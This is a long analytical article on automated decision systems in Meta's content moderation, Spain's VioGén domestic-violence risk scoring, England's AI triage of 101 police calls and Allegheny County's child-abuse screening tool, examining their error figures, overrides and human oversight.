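Meta's main evidence for the new systems comes from its own internal tests, in which, on average, they made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more actual violations. Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the system. These reviewers seem to serve the same purpose as the panel of doctors in the study of eye photographs.

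The percentages are relative, and Meta's statement gave no starting rate. A 13% reduction would bring an error rate of 10% down to 8.7%, or one of 2% down to about 1.7%. It would also be possible for the average to improve while the hardest cases got worse. Suppose that reviewers and a model each judge the same 10,000 posts, of which 500 depend heavily on context, such as satire or political slang:

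| | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 routine posts | 475 (5%) | 330 (3.5%) |
| 500 posts that depend on context | 100 (20%) | 170 (34%) |
| All 10,000 posts | 575 | 500 |

In this invented example, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers overall, but it misjudges a third of the posts that depend on context, compared with a fifth for reviewers. Meta's real results may be quite different, but an overall average wouldn't show whether they are.

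Meta's few results for individual categories suggest that performance varies a lot. For adult sexual solicitation, AI found more than twice as many violations as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta may have measured this differently from the overall figure, but if the two are comparable, the other categories together must have improved by less than 13%, and some may have got worse. Most of Meta's published successes concern fraud, impersonation and solicitation, where decisions depend more on facts than they do for political speech.

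Language models may well handle satire better than Meta's older software, which was sometimes poor at it. But the 13% figure compares the models with people, and many people are good at recognising jokes in their own language. A model can also cover a language without judging posts in it well, and a language with few speakers hardly affects a global average. The meaning of a word can also depend on who uses it. In 2026 the Oversight Board took up five posts that Meta had removed for containing slurs, although the users had applied the words to themselves or used them positively. Meta reversed its decisions after the Board selected the cases.

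A simple count of mistakes also treats wrongly removing a shoe advertisement the same as wrongly removing a post protesting against the police. Meta could at least publish the count for political posts separately.

### What Meta's employees say

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian reported that Meta employees thought the change was going badly. As Harrison Dupré recounts, they described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. They said the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left alone. One employee had tried to contact other teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach somebody who could help with a complicated case. The Financial Times had earlier reported similar worries from insiders, along with a complaint that Meta lacked adequate measures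 of how the models performed. Meta rejected that complaint.

Meta replied to the Guardian with its 13% and 10% figures, called claims of political bias baseless and pointed out that users can appeal. The employees were anonymous and gave no error rate in their published remarks. People who handle complaints see the failures and few of the successes, so they are poorly placed to judge whether mistakes have become more common overall. They are more likely to know whether anyone is available to correct mistakes, which Meta's averages do not measure. If a team loses half its staff while mistakes fall by 13%, each remaining person has about 74% more mistakes to deal with.

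The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, roughly six times as many per month. Because an outside group can count only the cases it learns about, the rise could mean that Meta took down more accounts, that more people knew where to report takedowns, or both. Meta was also only beginning to use its new systems during those six months, and the counts don't separate accounts disabled by AI from those disabled by people. The counts are a good reason to ask Meta for its own figures, but they can't show that the new models caused the increase.

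### A video that no reviewer saw

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it the next day as potentially harmful, but did not rank it high enough for human review. A few days later two users reported it as pornography, and one of them appealed when nothing happened. Neither the reports nor the appeal reached a reviewer, so the user who had appealed went to the Oversight Board and explained that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account.

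The software detected the video within a day, but this did not lead to a decision, so more accurate detection would not have solved the problem. Some governments now set deadlines for this kind of material. A 2025 US law requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a notification, and India allows 24 hours. These laws limit the company's freedom to decide which of these posts can wait.

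In the Board's view, human review did not fix the problem either. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists looked at the video, decided it broke no rule and restricted it to adults. Meta's policy requires some sign that the person shown did not consent, such as a report from that person. Since the woman had not reported the video, Meta said it had no indication that she was "a real person". The Board overturned the decision, reasoning that nobody consents by default to an AI-generated sexualised impersonation.

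Meta adopted its rule because it cannot easily check whether a stranger who reports an image is speaking for the person in it, and false reports could lead it to remove pictures that consenting adults had chosen to share. The Board had accepted in an earlier case that presuming a lack of consent would sometimes mean removing images shared with consent, but it considered this less serious than leaving victims to find and report the images themselves. Meta and the Board weighed the same two errors differently, and a better model could not have resolved that disagreement.

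The case also shows a weakness in testing AI against experienced reviewers. Such a test would have counted leaving the video up as correct, because Meta's specialists made the same decision.

### A cartoon that reviewers kept restoring

The Colombian cartoon imitated the crest of the national police. It showed three officers kicking and beating a man on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick". A Facebook user posted it as a comment in September 2020, during widespread protests after a police killing. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched a picture in an image bank for criminal organisations. By then it had received three views and no reports.

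A reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image goes into this kind of bank, but the cartoon got through anyway. The software then removed identical images. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210. The user whose case reached the Board was among the few who lost. Meta upheld that removal under a different rule, then later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

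Reviewers therefore overrode the software 210 times, but each override restored only one post. The image stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board contacted the company. Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, so outsiders can't tell how many people lost a post and never appealed.

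Meta agreed to part of what the Board wanted in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends action on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if these are a reasonable share of all the appeals. People then review the image again. This remedy is sensible because a few human decisions can stop the automated action as well as correct individual results. Meta refused to publish how often each policy's banks contain mistakes, arguing that the figures would be confusing on their own and give an incomplete picture of its system.

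### When Meta bans an account

Losing an account matters more than losing a single post because it can mean losing a business or contact with friends. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was the Board's first ruling on a permanent ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but had serious concerns about how Meta reached the decision and how it treats banned users in general.

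Meta usually disables an account once it has a certain number of strikes. When Meta removes a post, it may give the account a strike that expires after a year. As strikes add up, Meta restricts the account, for example by blocking live broadcasts. A severe enough violation can also lead to a ban by itself. This account had received ten restrictions and was close to the limit, but Meta's specialists banned it because of the threats.

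A strike makes an earlier decision, even a mistaken one, count against a user later. When Meta corrected its removals of the Colombian cartoon, it also had to cancel any strikes and restrictions that had come with them. A mistaken removal could therefore have helped get someone banned months later, and a person reviewing the ban might have seen only a long list of violations.

Meta did not promptly review either threat against the journalist. It acted after she complained to employees she knew, who had to raise the matter with internal teams twice. A target without such contacts would have had to rely on the ordinary reporting system, which had not dealt with the threats.

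More than 750 people and organisations sent the Board comments on the case. Many were users who said Meta had banned them without a clear reason, often for child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. Some said they could not appeal, and others thought software had decided their appeals. The commenters are not a representative sample, and the Board did not rule on their individual complaints. Still, the Board had received similar complaints since 2020, so the problem is older than Meta's new models. Meta's promise that people will make the final decision won't help users if their appeals never reach a person.

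The Board set out principles for Meta and other companies. Companies should tell users the detailed reasons for a ban and whether automation played a part, let them explain in writing why they think the ban is wrong, and give borderline cases priority for human review. The Board also suggested a long but temporary suspension for some serious violations, which would make a mistaken decision easier to undo.

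The Board thought that Meta's AI support assistant might help users understand the rules. Meta designed it to explain removals and appeal options, among other things. But Social Media Today reports that thieves took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support system to send verification codes to a different email address. Meta says it has fixed the fault. Some people who wrote to the Board had lost their accounts after strangers broke into and used them, so a weak support system could create more cases for people to sort out.

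*Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), which the Oversight Board announced on 2 December, concerns another ban. The Instagram account had a photograph of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders as its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. After two users reported it, a human reviewer judged that the picture broke the rules, and Meta disabled the account. Meta treats the same photograph as more serious in a profile than in a post because it takes a profile picture as a sign of what the account is for. The owner did not appeal. Under the March plan, a model could make the reviewer's initial judgement, and without an appeal no person would have to check it.

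### Training on past decisions

Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise. Reviewers made these decisions using what they knew about local politics, new slang and the difference between a threat and a joke. As the models take over, people will make fewer of these decisions, while language and politics keep changing.

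The remaining human decisions will also come from a narrower range of cases. If people mainly review appeals and posts the model classifies with low confidence, they will rarely see its high-confidence mistakes. For example, if a harmless phrase becomes popular and the model classifies it as a threat, people may review the phrase only when users appeal, and some users will give up instead. If Meta then trains a new model on the old one's decisions, the new model will learn to make the same mistake.

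Large language models partly ease this problem. They can follow a written policy, so they may need fewer examples than older software, and Meta can change the instructions when the policy changes. Meta still needs people to check that the model applies the instructions as intended. According to the Financial Times, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Comparing both models with recent human decisions would help show where they differ and which is right, much as old mammograms helped researchers compare two versions of the breast-screening software.

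To estimate the model's error rate, Meta could give reviewers a random sample of the posts that the model handled alone, without showing them its answers. An overall average need not be expensive. If the rate is around 5%, a sample of 400 posts would measure it to within about two percentage points. But separate samples of that size for 20 policy areas in each of 100 languages would require 800,000 human decisions. Meta could reduce the cost by sampling most heavily where mistakes would do the greatest harm.

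Meta says it monitors its models continuously and plans to strengthen its specialist teams. The models may learn better from specialists' decisions than from those of hurried contractors. But people become experienced reviewers by judging many posts, including ordinary ones. If Meta keeps testing its models against its most experienced reviewers, it will need a way to train new reviewers to replace them once the models handle most ordinary posts.

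## Police work: domestic violence in Spain and non-emergency calls in England and Wales

In most of Spain, a police officer interviews every woman who reports violence by her partner or former partner. A program called VioGén then estimates how likely the man is to attack her again, and this estimate largely determines how the police protect her. The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, three years after Spain passed a law on gender violence. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own forces.

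### From the interview to the risk level

*Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género* (San Martín Segura, 2023) describes how the system worked under a 2019 protocol. The officer interviews the woman and the man, and sometimes other people who know them, then fills in an on-screen form, marking each risk indicator yes, no or unknown. The first form had 20 indicators and later versions have had 35 or more. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* reproduces some of the questions, such as whether the violence has escalated in the last six months and whether the woman has told the man she wants to leave him.

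Some answers count for more than others, for example those about jealousy or suicidal behaviour. In the simplest formula of this kind, each answer *x* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, each has a weight *w*, and the score is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The risk level depends on which thresholds the score passes. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, told the research group AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm was simple but declined to disclose the exact formula (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, 2020), so outsiders don't know the weights or the thresholds. The program doesn't learn from new cases, so the same answers produce the same level until somebody changes the rules.

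The original system had five levels. Women at the lower ones mainly received follow-up calls and occasional discreet checks. At higher levels the police might patrol near a woman's home, give her an alarm button or track the man's movements, and in extreme cases they guarded her around the clock. The 2019 protocol also set the longest time that officers could leave a case before assessing it again. The table gives these intervals alongside the caseload on 31 August 2026, which comes from Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas*:

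| Risk level | Longest interval between assessments (2019 protocol) | Active cases, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 90 days | level abolished in 2025 |
| Low | 60 days | 89,016 |
| Medium | 30 days | 16,355 |
| High | 7 days | 1,157 |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 21 |

Spain had 106,992 active gender violence cases by early November, 1,046 of them at high or extreme risk, according to Europa Press' *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género* (2026).

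Officers use a second form for reassessments, which they must also carry out after any new attack. San Martín Segura explains that the designers tuned the first form to miss as few dangerous cases as possible, even if it overrated the risk in others, but put more weight on avoiding false positives in the second. The designers would rather protect too many women when the police know little about a case, but are more reluctant later to spend police time on women who seem safe.

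Since 2019 VioGén has also separately calculated the risk that the man will kill. The result can automatically raise the case's risk level and mark it as one "of special relevance". The police recommend that the court order an expert assessment in marked cases. By August 2026, 14,046 active cases carried this mark, which is 80% of all cases at medium risk or above. The share is this high partly because the same calculation can move a case up a level. But a mark this common can't help a court much in choosing which of these cases to examine first.

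### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

Under the 2019 protocol, officers could raise the program's level if they thought it was too low, but they could not lower it. This makes sense if missing a dangerous man is much worse than protecting a woman who turns out to be safe. But it also prevented officers from taking time away from a case they thought the program had overrated and spending it on another.

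*Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), an official guide from the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, describes the assessment as an aid to the professional who decides. The ministry has since repeated this principle to researchers helping it revise VioGén. Their director said the ministry would not accept an algorithm deciding by itself, according to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*. The 2019 rule only partly followed this principle, because the program set a minimum level of protection that officers could raise but not lower.

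### VioGén 2 and the next revision

In January 2025 the ministry announced VioGén 2, a new version with a new protocol. The protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which replaced the 2019 protocol and five other instructions. The new model removed the negligible risk level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. Each of the four remaining levels carries compulsory protective measures, as the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) explains. Some complex cases now also go through a period of special supervision before the police close them.

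The larger change to the form is still to come. In January 2026 ministry officials told El País that they would add indicators for attempted strangulation, digital violence, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. They also expected to drop some old indicators that no longer helped to predict attacks, according to the newspaper's *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). That month a woman in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga, was killed after her risk was rated low, the latest such case, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). By May a team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche was testing and recalibrating the form. El Español calls this work "VioGén 2.0", but it is separate from the VioGén 2 of January 2025.

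In December 2026 the ministry was still preparing the new protocol, after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the next government will have to introduce it, because Spain had a caretaker government at the time.

The delay shows why officers need the power to override VioGén's rating. López Ossorio called attempted strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence in cases with previous physical violence. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible, and he killed her about a month later. An officer who knows what strangulation can mean can raise the risk level at once, while adding a new indicator takes years of research and then government approval.

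### What the killings show about the score

In 2024 the New York Times examined reports by a Spanish judicial agency on women killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment. The reports came out almost every year from 2010 to 2022 and gave the risk levels of 98 women. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, at negligible or low risk.

This sounds damning, but about 83% of active cases in 2024 were also at these two levels. If the levels had been no better than random, we would expect about 81 of the 98 killings to have followed a negligible or low rating:

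| | Negligible or low | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active cases, 2024 | 83% | 17% |
| Killings in the judicial reports | 55 | 43 |
| Killings to expect if levels were random | 81 | 17 |

On these figures, a woman rated medium or above was about 3.8 times as likely to be killed by her partner as a woman rated lower. VioGén could therefore rank danger usefully and still give a low rating to most of the women later killed, because so many women have low ratings.

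The figure of 3.8 is very rough, because the killings took place over more than a decade and the 83% describes a single moment. The form changed several times during those years, and the 2019 revision alone almost doubled the number of high-risk cases, according to López Ossorio. If only 70% of women had been at the two lowest levels during the years of the killings, the ratio would fall to about 1.8. If 56% had been, women at the higher levels would have been no more likely to be killed than the rest. The ministry's objection is that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner from the one the police had assessed.

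The 43 deaths may also understate how much danger women at the higher levels were in, because patrols and tracking may have saved some of them. If so, VioGén would look worse at ranking danger than it is, because the police acted on its ratings.

Killings are also too rare to be a good test on their own. By the ministry's count, partners or former partners have killed 247 women assessed by VioGén since 2007, about 0.03% of the victims in the system. Repeat attacks are much more common. About 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. The program ranked these two groups correctly, but most people would not call a one in seven chance of another attack low. The real rates may be higher, since some women don't go back to the police.

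A 2017 validation study by López Ossorio and his team found an "area under the curve" of between 0.658 and 0.8, AlgorithmWatch reports. This is the chance that VioGén gave a higher score to a randomly chosen woman whose partner attacked her again than to one whose partner did not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. VioGén therefore ranked such pairs correctly between about two thirds and four fifths of the time, which is useful but far from certain. The people who tested the program had also built it. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether the ministry put the thresholds in the right places.

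The Spanish government says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. We can't credit the whole fall to VioGén, because the police, the courts and public attitudes to domestic violence may also have changed. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared tools of this kind, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was among the best available, but later told the New York Times that its effectiveness was unclear. Both can be true, because VioGén may predict attacks better than other tools without anyone knowing how many it prevents.

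VioGén also can't help women the police don't know about. Between 2007 and 2024, partners or former partners killed 990 women, 743 of whom were not in the system.

### Why officers accept the score

Spanish officials told the New York Times that officers accept VioGén's rating about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch traces the same figure to a 2014 study, so it may describe an earlier version and a smaller caseload. The high agreement raises concern about automation bias, but it could have other explanations.

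The acceptance figure is hard to interpret because officers are not allowed to lower a level. If officers thought the level was too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 15%, the records would show 95% acceptance, even though officers disagreed with the program in 20% of cases.

Officers also provide the program's information. An officer who senses danger may mark a doubtful answer as yes, and the resulting risk level then partly reflects the officer's own view. The officer's agreement with that level is therefore less surprising than agreement with an independent opinion would be.

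The officer and the program may also lack the same facts. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid after her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. Her neighbours had heard screams, but they told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the officers accepted the rating. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. An officer with only the answers on the form might reasonably have accepted the low rating. The greater failure may have been in collecting the information, and more willingness to override the score would not necessarily have fixed it.

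Officers may also lack the time to interview neighbours. A police union said that some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims each, and a commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrive there every day. Raising a risk level adds to this work, because the police then have to provide more protection and reassess the case sooner. Officers who leave a score unchanged therefore don't necessarily trust it.

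The rating can also protect the officer. An officer who accepts a low rating has at least followed the procedure if the woman dies. Susana Pavlou, who co-authored a European Union report on such systems, said the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility for assessing the situation.

The ministry could use its own records to compare women whose level an officer raised with women who had the same score but whose level stayed the same. If the men in the first group attacked again more often despite the extra protection, the officers had probably noticed something that the form did not capture. The ministry could also check whether officers with fewer cases raise levels more often, which would suggest that busier officers lack the time to do so. People sometimes notice wrong scores, as child protection staff in Pennsylvania did when a technical fault produced them.

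A better test would be to ask officers for their own rating before they see the program's. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies AI's influence on people's decisions, recommends this order, which the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD also followed. Officers would still enter the answers themselves, so the two ratings would not be fully independent, but the ministry would learn how often the ratings differ. Cases that the officer rated as more dangerous than the program did could then go to a specialist.

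### How much protection to give women at low risk

Even with a much better score, someone would still have to decide how much the police should do for a woman with a 14% chance of another attack, weighing her safety against that of other women who need the same officers. Tracking a man also restricts his freedom, perhaps before any court has convicted him.

The police can't treat everyone as high risk. If they moved one in ten of the low-risk cases of August 2026 to medium, the number of medium-risk cases would rise by about 8,900, or 54%. Without more officers, the women already classed as medium risk would get less attention. But the size of the police budget is a political choice, so the ministry can't treat the shortage of officers as unavoidable.

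Risk alone doesn't show where extra protection would do the most good. If *p* is the chance of another attack and *e* is the share of attacks that the protection would prevent, then protecting 100 women prevents

100 × *p* × *e*

attacks. Suppose, to take invented figures, that extra patrols prevent 30% of attacks on women whose risk is 14%, but only 10% of attacks on women whose risk is 35%, because the most determined men ignore them. The patrols would prevent 4.2 attacks per 100 women in the first group and 3.5 in the second. The police might still choose the second group if the attacks there were more likely to be fatal. VioGén estimates something close to *p*, but the ministry would need to study its protective measures to estimate *e*.

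Some victims' groups argue that there should be no low rating, because reporting a violent man is one of the most dangerous moments for a woman. Abolishing the negligible level was a small step in that direction. It was a decision that every woman with an active case should get at least the measures for low risk, and it did not require better prediction.

A "low" rating can also do harm after the police have used it. Hemid obtained a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it, according to her family and friends, and moved to within 500 metres of her home. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Judges also see the rating, and the judge who refused González Escarraman a restraining order cited it. People treated a rating meant for allocating police time as evidence of safety, much as the court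 in the Chambers case mistook a routine report for evidence of danger. Printing the known rate of further attacks next to the word "low" would make that mistake harder to make.

### Sorting 101 calls before anyone answers

A woman in VioGén has at least spoken to an officer, but in England and Wales the government is introducing a system that sorts callers to 101, the police non-emergency number, before any person hears them. The Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, published in August 2026, gives misdirected calls as the reason. About four million of the 20 million calls the line receives each year are for other organisations, such as local councils or the power-cut helpline. Until now, handlers could identify these calls only by answering them, so people who needed the police had to wait behind them.

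The caller says why they are ringing, and an AI model matches their answer to a list of likely reasons. If it isn't a police matter, the system directs the caller to the right organisation before they join the queue. The government is spending £1.4 million on the system and estimates that it could save up to £8.5 million a year, or about £2 for each misdirected call.

Several safeguards limit what the machine can do:

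- the system tells callers how it has understood their reason for calling, and they must accept or reject this;
- if the reason falls into a broad category, it asks extra questions to check whether anyone is at risk;
- if it is in any doubt, it passes the call straight to the police;
- callers can always ask for a handler, and the emergency number, 999, stays as it was.

These rules are sensible. Doubtful calls go to the police, since missing a victim is much worse than wasting a minute. The caller can also correct the machine immediately instead of appealing weeks later.

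But the caller's confirmation mainly shows that the system has interpreted the words correctly. Suppose someone reports shouting and banging in the flat next door. The system classifies the call as a noise complaint, the caller agrees, and the call goes to the council. The category matches what the caller said, but a man may be beating his wife next door. A trained handler might have asked whether the caller could hear children or whether this had happened before. The system's extra questions may catch such a call, depending on which categories trigger them and how well they are written. A victim who rings while her partner is in the room may also accept the wrong category because she can't speak freely.

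The Home Office tested the system in 15 police forces and reports that it successfully diverted minor traffic accidents, fly-tipping (illegal dumping of rubbish) and noise complaints. This shows that the system can recognise common non-police matters and pass them on. But the announcement gave no error rate and did not say how many callers the system wrongly sent elsewhere or how many gave up. The Home Office also claimed that the safeguards ensure nobody who needs the police is "ever" diverted by accident, which successful diversions can't establish.

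Even if the system wrongly diverted only one in 1,000 of the 16 million calls meant for the police each year, it would send away 16,000 callers. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need to check about 30,000 calls that did need the police and find none wrongly diverted. They would also have to check the diverted calls themselves, because a caller who gives up after reaching the council may never appear in police records.

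The old system also harmed people, since some who needed the police presumably hung up while waiting in the queue. The new one could well help more people than it harms. To find out, the Home Office could ask call handlers to listen to a random sample of diverted calls, with suitable privacy rules, and publish how many should have gone to the police.

PoliceAI, a national centre the government launched in June 2026, could do this. It has £75 million over three years to test AI tools and spread them to all forces. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the Home Office promises independent tests for accuracy and bias, and a public register of the tools police use, with a first version due by the autumn. The Spanish government, by contrast, was still refusing to let outsiders audit VioGén when the New York Times investigated it 17 years after its launch. The British register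 would be most useful if it listed each tool's error rates as well as its name. For the 101 system, the most important rate is how often it sends away someone who needed the police.

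## Calls about child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million people. People who call the county about a child in danger speak to a call worker, and no software diverts them first. The worker takes down the allegation, looks up the family and recommends whether to send an investigator to the home, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given both the worker and the supervisor a risk score to consider.

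Deciding whether to send an investigator involves a value judgment. The investigator may find a child who is being beaten or left without food, but the visit can also frighten a family whose main problem is poverty. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the county received more than 10,000 calls in 2016 about general protective services, its category for less clear-cut concerns, and that some reflected poverty rather than abuse.

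### From the call to the score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any call that alleges abuse as the state defines it. The county decides whether to investigate the other reports, most of which allege neglect. It investigated about 44% of these discretionary reports, which made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

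The worker runs the tool after reviewing the allegation and the family's history. It draws on the county's Data Warehouse, which held records from 29 areas of social services when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) described it. The tool uses earlier child protection reports, contact with courts and jails, use of other county services and the child's birth record. Its data includes information about the parents, the other children in the home and the alleged abuser as well as the child. Race is not an input. The first version also used public assistance records, but the county dropped these in November 2018.

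For each child, that first version predicted the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years if it did. The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker only the highest score in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the worker saw 15. The current version predicts only removal from home.

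The highest scores make an investigation the default. In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could still decide against an investigation if they recorded the reasons. Under the later protocol that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, a score above 17 has the same effect if at least one child is 16 or younger. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the tool recommends no investigation, and a worker can override this without a supervisor's approval. A high score is therefore harder to override than a low one. This is a milder version of the Spanish rule that let police raise VioGén's rating but not lower it.

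Investigators don't see the score. If they did, a high score might make them more likely to seek a child's removal, which would help make the prediction come true.

### Removal from home is not the same as danger

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". An older version called it a prediction of "future involvement in child welfare", which is closer to what the model estimates. The county can't count harm itself, so it uses removal from the home, which it can count, as a proxy. Caseworkers and a judge decide on removal, so the model predicts their decisions as well as what will happen to the child.

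Suppose 10% of the children in each of two groups are in serious danger. In the first group, officials notice the danger and remove the child in 60% of these cases. In the second, they do so in 30%, perhaps because those families have less contact with public services. If officials never remove a safe child, the removal rates will be 6% and 3%. A model that predicts removal perfectly will rate the first group as twice as risky, although the children in both groups are in equal danger. A model that predicts new reports has a similar weakness, because new reports depend partly on how readily neighbours, teachers and doctors report a family.

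The proxy still carries useful information. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, checked the scores of a similar tool in Colorado against hospital records that the tool's developers did not have. Children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment, and this held across racial and income groups. So the tool can rank children by danger to some extent, but the study doesn't show that a score of 15 means the same danger in a family the county knows well as in one it hardly knows.

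### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than a year, some Allegheny workers saw the wrong scores because a technical fault made database searches return zeros for some inputs, such as items in a family's history. Setting this up as an experiment would have been unethical, but the fault allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to test whether workers followed mistaken scores. They recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores. They excluded cases in which workers had no choice, which left 11,802 reports.

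The share of reports investigated stayed at about 45% after the county introduced the tool, probably because the number of investigators limited how many cases they could take. But workers chose different families to investigate. They investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% of the cases that would have qualified before the tool.

Workers also departed from the tool much more often than Spanish police depart from VioGén. They investigated 66% of the cases that displayed the mandatory label, and only 57% of those where the label was wrong. The result was clearest among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, where workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on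 to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers who ignored the score completely could have produced much the same pattern, because they could look up the records that the correct score summarises. The change after 2016 makes this unlikely, since workers clearly took some notice of the tool. But they may have given the score limited weight and relied on what they read and heard, without recognising individual scores as wrong.

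The study has other limits. Most of the errors were small. Workers noticed scores that were too low much more reliably than scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Some scores differed when recalculated because information about the family, such as who the alleged abuser was, had changed in the meantime. A worker who had learned this on the phone would then seem to have corrected the tool. These workers had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool already in place will do as well.

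### What the tool would have done alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those of a hypothetical system that investigated every family with a score of 15 or more. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions and would have been 20 points under the system's.

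County staff then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including identity numbers that belonged to more than one child. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with corrected data. The last row of the table applies a stricter rule to the same figures:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
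|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 and over | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding still holds and doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. But the gap in workers' decisions was almost as small before they had the tool. The comparison is therefore a good argument against letting the tool decide alone, which the county says it never does, but only weak evidence that the tool made workers' decisions more equal.

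The researchers also withdrew their claim that the tool was more accurate than the workers. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%. The researchers had counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again. Both outcomes depend partly on whether the county investigated, so neither set of figures can show whether the tool or the workers were better at finding children in danger.

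The researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to learn how they reached their decisions. Most of the explanations concerned facts that the score left out or misrepresented. A family that had used public mental health services more than 50 times scored 20, but the caseworker saw no use in an investigation because the child was already in custody. In another case, a friend reported a mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because of the young children, serious dental problems and a recent truancy report. The caseworker would not have recommended it if only one or two of these factors had been present.

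Several workers said they did not consider race at all, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers did consider racial bias in who gets reported. One described a dentist who had spent five years trying to get a 15-year-old boy to come in. The boy needed nine root canals, and the caseworker believed the dentist had not reported the family because it was white. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed the workers the racial figures before asking about them. So the interviews are better evidence of how workers think about the tool than of what caused the gap in 2017.

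### The records and the people who read them

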